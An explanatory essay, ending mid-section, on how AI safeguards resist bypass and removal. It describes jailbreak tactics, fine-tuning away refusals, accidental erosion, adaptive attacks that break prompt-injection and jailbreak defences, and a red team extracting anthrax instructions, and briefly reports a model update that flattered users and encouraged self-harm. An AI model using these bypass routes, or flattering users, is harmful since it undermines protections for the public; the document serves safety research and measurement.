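# How well AI safeguards resist removal and bypass, whatever their developers intend

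## What AI safeguards are and how they can be undone

AI safeguards are technical and operational measures that developers build into and around an AI system to stop it from giving people harmful help. The best-known examples are in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These chatbots normally decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The safety of releasing such models depends largely on how hard their safeguards are to undo.

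The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the Cabinet Office, tests leading AI systems and their safeguards before and after release. It has no regulatory power, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. It shares the problems it finds with the companies that make the systems, which then try to fix them.

Suppose a company sells an AI chemistry assistant to students and laboratory staff. The assistant explains reactions, checks calculations and helps plan experiments, but it refuses to answer questions about making chemical weapons.

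### How developers train a language model

A language model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights determine what the model produces, and training sets them. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text. The model predicts how each text continues, and whenever the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

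The result is a base model. The one used to build the chemistry assistant has learned a great deal of chemistry from textbooks, papers and web pages, including some that is dangerous. It does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them.

The developer then fine-tunes the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning makes the same kind of small adjustments to the same weights. In one version, people write example answers for the model to imitate. In another, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the training rewards the kinds they prefer. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than pre-training. Some researchers have transferred strong abilities from one model to another with as few as 1,000 examples.

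Fine-tuning is much better at changing how a model responds than at changing what it knows. Evidence suggests that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A chemistry assistant trained to refuse weapons questions therefore probably still has the knowledge to answer them. Anyone who can adjust the model's weights can also fine-tune it further, starting from where the developer stopped.

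### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The company collects weapons questions, pairs them with polite refusals and trains the assistant on the pairs. It usually adds adversarial training, in which staff devise trick questions that get past the refusals and then train the assistant to refuse those too. Adversarial training is inherently limited because developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

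Developers also place classifiers around the model. These are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that sort text as acceptable or not. One classifier can stop a weapons question before it reaches the chemistry assistant, and a second can block the assistant's reply. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though the filters take extra computing power and some attacks get through. Someone who wants weapons advice from a system with both classifiers and refusal training has to defeat all of these safeguards in the same exchange.

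Other safeguards apply to the user. The company can ask customers who they are, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. For instance, it may notice that one customer's forty questions add up to a synthesis route, even though no single question looked alarming. Bans can also shut out researchers who probe the system to make it safer.

Patching addresses weaknesses found after release. For example, a tester reports a phrasing that gets past the model's refusals, and the company retrains the model or adjusts a classifier. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats this maintenance as a type of safeguard and recommends that developers keep reassessing their defences, because new attacks may defeat a system that was robust at launch.

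The remaining approach is to leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. Sorting text on that scale is expensive and error-prone, and whether a document is harmful often depends on who is reading it and why. Filtering also seems to work better on whole fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours such as rudeness. The chemistry assistant is a difficult case because much of what a weapons maker would need is ordinary chemistry that customers pay for. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how well filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

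### Hosted and open-weight models

The number of these safeguards an attacker faces depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users send it requests through a website, an app or a programming interface without access to the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private.

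Anyone who downloads the chemistry assistant can run it on their own machine and choose what other software runs with it. The company's classifiers were separate programs on its own servers, so the new operator can leave them out. The company also has no account to close. AISI judges in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that these external safeguards become "largely infeasible" once weights are public. Any safeguards trained into the weights are copied along with them.

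| Safeguard | Where it operates | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Remains at first, but users can train it away |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | In the weights | Remains; a user has to supply the missing knowledge |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Around the model | Users can leave them out |
| Account checks and bans | At the point of access | Nobody needs an account |
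| Patching | On the developer's servers | Old copies keep the weakness |

Filters that a developer publishes alongside the weights still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and companies that build products on the model can install them ready-made. AISI makes this point in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, though it also calls such filters trivial to disable.

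Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show how patching differs between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Download sites can delist a model, which deters casual users, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers need to set the margin of safety differently for an open-weight model, because they will have so few ways to intervene after release.

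Open-weight models also trail hosted ones by only four to eight months, according to outside data cited in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. If that still holds, an ability that companies now restrict with classifiers will probably appear in downloadable models within a year.

The distinction between hosted and open-weight models is not strict. Some companies let customers change a hosted model's behaviour by fine-tuning it through a programming interface, without giving them the weights. Someone who stole a hosted model's weights could also remove the safeguards, much as they could with a downloaded open-weight model, and would have a more capable system. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

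### Bypass, removal and erosion

A bypass gets harmful help from a system whose safeguards are still in place. The usual method is a jailbreak, an input that the safeguards fail to catch. If the chemistry assistant refuses a question, the user might disguise it, ask it in a language that was rare in the training data, or split it into innocent-looking parts spread over several conversations. Many current models resist most of the older tricks, but new ones keep appearing. One public competition gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Some jailbreaks work on only a few requests, while a universal jailbreak works on nearly all requests of a given kind.

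Developers and governments use red teams, groups of people who look for such weaknesses before others find them. The New York Times reporter watched AISI's red team ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, but after the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually gave a detailed answer. AISI passes such findings to the developer, who can respond because a bypass doesn't change the system and, on a hosted model, leaves a trace on the developer's servers.

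Removal changes the system so that the safeguard no longer works. Someone who has downloaded the chemistry assistant can fine-tune it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing weapons questions. This is a form of tampering, which means altering a model's weights or internal activity. The change persists across requests, so the user no longer needs to disguise them. The altered model can also be copied and given to people with no technical skill. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

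Developers have tried to train models that withstand this kind of fine-tuning, with weak results so far. AISI found that a few dozen training examples could undo the methods available at the time within minutes, and a later update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the figure at fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them onerous. However, removing a model's refusals does not teach it something it never learned. If the company had kept the relevant chemistry out of the training data, a user who trained away the refusals would get a model that complied but could offer little help, and would have to find the missing material elsewhere.

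Safeguards can also be removed from a hosted model if its developer sells fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration of removal on both Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted, and argues from it that limiting the release of weights does not address the underlying weakness. That seems too strong, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and refuse a customer, which nobody can do once a person has downloaded a copy. But inspection can miss things, and researchers have built training sets to remove safeguards in which every example looks innocent.

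The third kind of failure can happen without an attacker. For example, a university department might fine-tune the chemistry assistant on its own course notes and a standard set of harmless questions and answers. Afterwards the assistant explains the notes well, but it also answers some weapons questions that it used to refuse. The department may never find out, since its staff have no reason to ask about weapons. Qi, Zeng and colleagues described this kind of erosion in 2023, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) lists later work that supports their finding. In that later work, He and colleagues found in 2024 that harmless examples weaken safeguards when the model represents them much as it represents harmful ones.

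Researchers do not fully agree on why further training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that refusal training mostly shapes the first few words of a reply and that refusals depend on a small portion of the weights. Either would make refusals easy to disturb by accident. Another proposal is that pre-training has a lasting influence because it uses far more text, so any new training lets the model drift back towards its earlier behaviour. Whatever the cause, a company that adapts someone else's model cannot assume that the original refusals still work and has to test them again.

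Accidental erosion and deliberate removal of safeguards can leave a model in the same condition. Someone examining the altered chemistry assistant without a record of its training might well be unable to tell whether the last person to fine-tune it was a careless lecturer or someone who wanted a weapons adviser.

The developer doesn't need any of this, because it can switch the safeguards off itself. The company behind the chemistry assistant might turn off the weapons classifier for every customer, or only for a defence laboratory whose staff it has vetted. AISI counts giving vetted users this kind of access as a safeguard, reasoning that a developer who can give trusted users a less restricted system can keep a stricter one for everyone else.

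## Why a safeguard's strength and its developer's sincerity are separate questions

Suppose two companies sell the same chemistry assistant, with the same weights and classifiers and equally watchful staff. One company added the safeguards because its founders fear chemical attacks, and the other because its insurer insisted. A jailbreak that works on one assistant will work on the other, and an attacker will need as much time to find it on either one.

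People who argue about AI companies often run the two matters together. They take a company's good intentions as a reason to trust its safeguards, or its bad ones as a reason to dismiss them. The argument for keeping strength and sincerity apart has three premises:

1. A safeguard prevents misuse only if undoing it costs more than the attacker will pay.
2. That cost depends on the system as the developer has built it and runs it, and not on the developer's motives.
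3. People who do not know the motives can measure the cost.

If these claims are true, people can judge a safeguard without first settling whether its developer is sincere, and they still have to judge it even if they know the developer is sincere.

### Cost, system and measurement

Removing or bypassing a safeguard can take time, skill, computing power and money, and the attacker risks getting caught. Attackers differ in how much of this they will accept. If a skilled person needs three weeks to get a synthesis route out of the chemistry assistant, a curious student will give up, but a well-funded group may continue. A safeguard must be hard to defeat to prevent misuse, but that doesn't guarantee prevention, since an attacker who finds the assistant too difficult may get the same help from a downloadable model.

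Motives do affect what a company builds. A worried company will probably spend more on red-teaming than an indifferent one, so across the industry sincerity and strength may well go together. The premise about motives makes a narrower claim, which is that they make no further difference once the system is fixed. Let H be the event that an attacker with a given budget gets harmful help, S the system as built and run, and M the developer's motives. Then:

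P(H | S, M) = P(H | S)

For a given system, an attacker's chance of success is the same whatever the developer's motives. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Motives can still be informative when the system is unknown. Someone who has never seen either assistant tested might reasonably expect the worried company's assistant to have stronger safeguards, but that expectation adds less information as the tests improve.

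The system "as run" includes the people who operate it. A company whose staff act on misuse alerts has a stronger safeguard than one whose staff ignore them. The first company's staff may respond because the company is sincere, but a tester can trigger a few alerts and see whether anyone responds without judging sincerity.

Testers measure a safeguard's strength by attacking the system and recording how much effort the attack took. AISI's red team, for example, did not need to judge the company's sincerity to get its anthrax answer from the chatbot. Such tests are better at proving weakness than strength, because one harmful answer shows that the safeguard can fail, while a failed attack shows only that these testers did not succeed with the time and skill they had. A statement about a safeguard's strength therefore needs to include how much effort the testers made.

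*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) asked AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. Dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had little means of telling whether these organisations followed them. "We take chemical weapons seriously" is too vague to be a verifiable claim, but "Ten chemists with forty hours each got no usable answer to any of our fifty weapons questions" would qualify, because another ten chemists could repeat the test. The report compares this with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, institutions and engineering behind aircraft safety rather than on a manufacturer's publicity.

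### Four combinations of sincerity and strength

Suppose a company that sincerely worries about safety spends a year on its classifiers, and none of the red teams it hires can get past its assistant's safeguards. The company's sincerity explains why it did the work, but the protection comes from the classifiers. A cynical rival that copied them and ran them equally well would get the same protection.

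A sincere developer can produce a weak safeguard, probably quite often, because the technical problem is hard. The researchers who tried to make open-weight models withstand fine-tuning presumably wanted to succeed, yet AISI needed only minutes to undo the methods available at the time. A weak safeguard therefore does not prove bad faith, though it can be some evidence about a company's priorities if a stronger one was cheap and well known. For example, customers might fairly ask why a hosted chemistry assistant has no classifiers when all its competitors do. Even then, incompetence or lack of money might explain their absence.

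The company with the demanding insurer shows that an insincere developer can have a strong safeguard, so good test results don't prove that a developer is sincere. Fear of lawsuits or a defence customer with strict requirements might have the same effect as the insurer. Regulation often aims to make developers build strong safeguards whether or not they are sincere. Brundage and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection law, which penalises developers that fail to protect privacy adequately, even if their managers care about privacy.

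A company that wants only the appearance of safety might train its assistant to refuse just the dozen weapons questions that journalists usually try. A tester who varied the questions would soon find the weakness, but would get the same result from a well-meaning company that had overlooked the other questions. To tell the two companies apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as budgets, internal messages or employee testimony.

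### Safetywashing

Companies can also mislead people about safety without intending to. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. They suspected that many standard safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was.

To find out, they scored 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and commonsense reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce each model's results to one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

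Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked model capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore expect a better TruthfulQA score just from building a larger model, and could report the gain as a safety improvement without stating anything false.

Resistance to jailbreaks, by contrast, was negatively correlated with capability. The correlations ranged from −28% to −43% on three sets of attacks, so the more capable models among those tested tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. They also tended to have more dangerous knowledge, which meant their safeguards had more to block. On a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where a higher score means that the model knows less, the correlations with capability were between −81% and −88%.

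These results favour jailbreak tests over many other safety measures, but they do not show that any particular jailbreak test is good. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability does not guarantee a benchmark's quality. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacks were prepared in advance using other models. A developer might do well against a fixed set of attacks by training on similar ones. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, would be a harder test.

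None of these measurements depends on what a developer intended. Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause of safetywashing, especially when companies face public pressure or scrutiny from regulators, but they also write that people can exploit the confusion "intentionally or not". In one of their examples, Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 77% correlation with capability, so they were a poor measure of safety whether the company chose them carelessly or to look good.

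### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a US senator who argues that the president had warning of an international crisis and failed to act. The president dismisses the argument as "politically motivated". Even if it was, the president may still have ignored the warnings.

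People can also make this mistake in a claim's favour. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that she would lose her seat otherwise. It would be fallacious to conclude from her motive that the position is wrong. If the same position had cost her campaign donations, people might admire her courage, but it would be equally fallacious to conclude that she was right. Likewise, neither a company's wish to impress regulators nor its founders' sincere fear of catastrophe determines whether its classifiers are strong or weak.

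A belief's origin is still sometimes relevant. Klement points out that if a belief came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, that is a good reason to think it is true. Someone who accepts a competent red team's findings without repeating its work reasons this way and commits no fallacy. Discrediting a belief by its origin is harder. Showing that it came from an unreliable process, such as wishful thinking, removes a reason to believe it but doesn't show that it is false, unless the process is wrong more often than right.

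A source's honesty also matters when it is giving testimony. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* says that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, though a liar's argument may be perfectly sound. If a company announces that its red team found no serious weaknesses and publishes nothing else, readers have only its word, so they should care whether it is honest. They need to rely on its word much less if it publishes the method and lets outsiders repeat the test.

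### Objections

A developer's motives affect whether a safeguard keeps working after it is tested. An indifferent company might pass an audit in March and then cut its monitoring team, leave new jailbreaks unpatched or loosen a classifier that annoys customers. This is a good reason to date every result and test again after changes. The March result still holds for the system that was tested, but that system is no longer the one in use. Between tests, anyone who relies on the safeguard has to predict how the company will behave, and its motives are reasonable evidence. They matter less for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot patch those copies.

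Developers can also influence the test. A company might submit a version with stricter classifiers than its customers get, or test ten versions and publish only the best result. Brundage and colleagues recognise that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and withholding information that could help attackers, and that the same reasons can tempt them to evade scrutiny. The researchers suggest giving independent auditors privileged and secure access.

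Such access can greatly reduce the need to trust the developer. Testers can buy an ordinary customer account and check that it gives the same results as the version they received. The parties can agree before the test what they will publish. Without such arrangements, trusting a published result partly means trusting the developer's honesty. Auditors also have their own interests, so Brundage and colleagues want governments and civil society to hold them to account.

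Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can test some important claims. Promises about the future are one example. A red team that attacks the current chemistry assistant cannot test the company's promise never to release an unsafe successor. A company's track record is useful evidence for such claims, and so are commitments that would harm the company if it broke them. Brundage and colleagues mention legally binding commitments and corporate structures that bring a company's financial interests closer to the public's. These make a promise more credible by changing what the company would gain from breaking it.

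Even a very costly commitment is only indirect evidence of a safeguard's strength. Brundage and colleagues draw on an account of trustworthiness that separates ability from benevolence and integrity. Giving up revenue for safety suggests that a company means well and will keep its word, but it is much weaker evidence that the company's engineers can build a classifier that works. A company might make great sacrifices for safety and still have weak safeguards, just as Klement's politician might sacrifice her donations and still be wrong about gun control.

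Given these objections, a safeguard's strength and its developer's sincerity are separate questions only for a particular system at a particular time. Testers can judge that system without considering motives only if they can examine the version in use and report what they find. When access is poor, or the question is about a future system, the developer's sincerity is legitimate evidence, though a good test would be better.

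### The dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

An argument in October 2025 shows that a dispute over motives may have little to do with safeguards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, had published an essay about his hopes and fears for AI. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where the technology was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He also urged AI companies to be open about what they were building (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

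David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X on 14 October, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

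Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He defended the company's support for SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The bill exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect startups, which are among its most important customers. He also listed Anthropic's work for the federal government, cited studies of political bias in AI models and noted that Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control.

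The law's exemption for small companies is relevant to the charge of regulatory capture because it makes the law a poor way to burden them directly. It does not rule out other forms of self-interest, such as gaining an advantage over large rivals. But neither man made a measurable claim about how hard it is to get harmful help from Claude, so a robustness test could settle very little of their disagreement.

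| Claim | Could a robustness test settle it? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wants regulation that serves its own interests (Sacks) | No | Lobbying records and internal messages |
| Anthropic is mainly responsible for state rules that hurt startups (Sacks) | No | The history of the bills and data on startups' costs |
| SB 53 protects startups through its exemption (Amodei) | No | The text of the bill and the revenues of the companies it covers |
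| Claude is not unusually biased politically (Amodei) | No | Comparisons of the answers that different models give |
| Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI (implied by Sacks) | In part | Robustness tests combined with measurements of uplift |
| Anthropic deploys AI responsibly (Amodei) | Only if Anthropic makes the claim more specific | Red-team results with the effort stated |

Sacks's charge of fear-mongering comes closest to a question about safeguards. A red team could test whether people can bypass Claude's safeguards to get help with weapons. Whether that help would be dangerous depends on uplift, which is how much using the system increases a person's chance of causing harm. If the tests found both weak safeguards and substantial uplift, Anthropic would have good reason to be alarmed about its own product. Sacks could still be right that the company was using the alarm to its advantage,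 because a true warning can also be commercially useful.

Amodei's assurance that Anthropic deploys AI "thoughtfully and responsibly" is too vague to test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Clark co-wrote with many others five years earlier while at OpenAI, offered a remedy. By that report's standard, Anthropic could have stated how many hours of expert attack Claude's safeguards against weapons requests had withstood, and which version was tested. Sacks or anyone else could then have asked an independent red team to check the figure without first agreeing about Anthropic's motives.

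## What removal and bypass cost, and how the cost is measured

If Anthropic announced that Claude's safeguards had withstood forty hours of expert attack, readers would still need to know who the experts were, what they knew about the safeguards and what they counted as a success. Computer security has a standard measure for such cases, the work factor, which is the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. The equivalent for an AI safeguard is its robustness: the lowest cost, over all attacks open to a stated attacker, of obtaining a stated level of harmful help from a model that is still capable. In symbols:

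R = min { C(a) : a ∈ 𝒜, Q(a) ≥ q, K(a) ≥ k }

𝒜 is the set of attacks that the attacker could carry out, and C(a) is the cost of attack a. Q(a) is how much harmful help the attack obtains, and K(a) is how capable the model remains. The tester chooses a threshold q for Q(a) and a threshold k for K(a) in advance. R is the lowest cost of any attack that meets both thresholds, so an attacker with a budget below R will fail.

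The definition uses the minimum because attackers can choose their method. If the chemistry assistant withstands nine kinds of attack for a month each but a tenth succeeds in an afternoon, its robustness is one afternoon.

### Attacker, success and retained capability

The idea of measuring robustness by the least an attacker must do to succeed is older than chatbots. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote mainly about image classifiers, for which a common measure is the smallest change to a picture that makes the program mislabel it. They advised researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities before testing, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since its design is unlikely to stay secret.

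A chemistry assistant's robustness can vary greatly between attackers. A student with a customer account can only send it messages, while someone who has the weights can also fine-tune it. The second person has more attacks to choose from, so the assistant's robustness against them can only be the same or lower.

The success threshold needs similar care. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading hosted models for the research organisation FAR.AI. Their automated grader counted an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. When they compared the grader with human judgements of 600 answers, it missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly flagged about 2% of the failures, so it probably made the models look somewhat safer than they were. But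 nobody checked whether the instructions would have worked.

The requirement that the model stay capable matters most for removal. An attacker who fine-tunes the chemistry assistant until it agrees to everything but can no longer do chemistry gains nothing. Some defences aim for this outcome by making harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, therefore measured both harmfulness and capability throughout their attacks on these defences. In several runs the model became harmful only as it became less capable, so a test of harmfulness alone would have overstated the attacker's success.

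Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which this loss of quality disappeared as models became more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

### Hitting time

For fine-tuning attacks, researchers can state the definition more exactly by counting updates, the small adjustments to the weights that make up training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the hitting time of one attack as the fewest updates that bring the model's harmful loss down to a threshold:

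τ(θ; A) = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε }

- θ is the released model's weights, and θₜ is the weights after t updates.
- A is the attack: which weights the attacker trains, with what algorithm and with how large an adjustment at each step.
- L is the harmful loss, the model's average error in predicting the answers in the attacker's set of harmful examples. A lower loss means that the model gives such answers more readily.
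- E is the average over the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples.
- ε is the threshold at which the attack counts as successful. If the loss never gets that low, the hitting time is infinite.

The robust version takes the minimum over a whole family of attacks, 𝔉:

τ(θ; 𝔉) = min { τ(θ; A) : A ∈ 𝔉 }

An attack counts only if the model retains enough capability afterward. The attacker may also alter the weights before training starts, and the hitting time leaves out that work unless someone adds it. The paper uses the definition to argue that removing harmful information from a model does not by itself guarantee a long hitting time.

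*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, shows that testing a defence with a single attack can be misleading. The team took versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model that developers of several defences had treated to suppress dangerous biological knowledge. They then tried to train the knowledge back in, varying only the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. One of the defences, TAR, trains the model against simulated attacks. It seemed to work very well at the lowest learning rate, where the model's score on a test of hazardous biology rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, the score reached 64% in about 66 steps.

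The length of the attack matters too. Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack for longer against six defences, on four models and at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Testing a defence for a fixed number of steps therefore doesn't show whether it would withstand a longer attack.

### What successful and failed attacks prove

A successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If a tester gets a synthesis route out of the chemistry assistant in ten hours, R is at most ten hours for anyone with the same access and skill. R may be far lower, because the tester may have missed an easier attack.

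A failed attack does not set a lower bound on the effort needed to remove or bypass a safeguard, because an untried method might take five minutes. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works. They also point out that random testing reveals little about rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

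Testers can sometimes put a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak, but only for a particular way of searching. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random. None was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If none of n random tries succeeds, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3 in n. They used this kind of reasoning to estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for either model would cost at least $14,200, if one exists.

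That figure applies to someone who picks techniques at random from the same collection. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, though such attacks are often more powerful. So $14,200 is a lower bound on the cost of one search method, and R could still be smaller.

### Adaptive attacks

Most tests of published defences have used methods such as a fixed list of old jailbreaks or a general-purpose attack program with its default settings. These are weaker than adaptive attacks, which attackers design for the particular defence.

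*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more effective attacks become when they are adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. They used four classes of attack: gradient-based methods, which use the model's internal calculations to improve an input; reinforcement learning; automated search; and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work.

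The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers, which mainly target jailbreaks, failed 98% and 100% of the time, respectively. Most of the others target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. One of these, MetaSecAlign, failed 2% of the time against a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the time against an adaptive one.

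Two defences did somewhat better. PIGuard, a classifier, failed 71% of the time. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know how it worked, and 95% of the time against one who did. Keeping MELON's design secret therefore reduced its failure rate by at most 19 percentage points.

These results are strong evidence against trusting fixed test sets, but little evidence of what a bypass costs. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and wrote that they were not studying how hard each defence was to break. In the attack on the classifiers, the attacker also received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which customers of a hosted model usually can't see. The percentages can't be compared between defences, because the team mostly followed each original paper's test.

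Automated attacks also did worse than people on a selected subset of the tests, succeeding 69% of the time while the human participants succeeded every time. This compares one program with the combined efforts of many people, but it suggests that a defence that has survived only automated attacks may still be easy for a person to beat.

### Attack success rate and the size of the budget

Robustness tests usually measure an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils under a stated attack and budget. Papers often report this rate for one or a few attempts per request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the rate after one attempt from the rate after N attempts, which counts an attack as successful if at least one attempt succeeds. The rate after N attempts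 is usually more relevant because attackers can automate thousands of attempts.

An invented example shows why the budget matters. Suppose testers try two safeguards on the same harmful requests and record the share that each one fails to stop:

| | 100 attempts per request | 10,000 attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 2% | 90% |
| Safeguard B | 20% | 25% |

A is ten times better than B against someone who makes 100 attempts, but much worse against someone who makes 10,000. Numbers like A's would arise if every attempt on every request had about a 1 in 4,300 chance of success, so that persistent attackers nearly always succeeded eventually. Numbers like B's would arise if about a fifth of the requests were easy and most of the rest were nearly impossible. A company worried about curious students might reasonably choose A, while one worried about well-funded groups should prefer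 B, provided the requests B fails on are not the most dangerous ones.

The comparison between A and B reverses in the same way for the average number of attempts per success, which *TRACE* (2026) calculates by dividing the average budget per request by the success rate. If the attacker always uses the full budget, a success at the smaller budget takes 5,000 attempts against A and 500 against B. At the larger budget, it takes about 11,100 against A and 40,000 against B.

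Feng and colleagues compared two methods of attack on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. They found that making simple random changes to the wording of the request was less successful than the other method on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

They also developed a way to predict the success rate at a large budget from a smaller test:

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

ASR(n) is the success rate testers measured after n attempts, and ASR(N) is the predicted rate after N. The number α describes how much the requests differ in difficulty, and is low when many of them almost never succeed. If α is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of requests that still fail. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The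 formula assumes that each attempt is independent and that the system stays the same, which may not hold if a developer bans the account or patches the weakness between attempts.

Published success rates often come from attacks run with unequal budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that tests using the same requests and grader often still let each attack keep its original search settings. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared multi-message attacks, first with up to 50 interactions and then with fewer. Some methods became much less successful with the smaller budget, while others hardly changed. A higher success rate may therefore reflect only a larger budget. One remedy is to report the number of harmful requests fulfilled at each level of effort, which gives an evasion cost curve.

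### Counting compute instead of attempts

The number of attempts is an inexact measure of an attacker's effort, because some attempts take far more computing power than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations an attacker's computers perform, including any spent on writing new inputs and grading the replies. They plotted the success rate against this total and recorded the point at which an attack first succeeded on half the requests.

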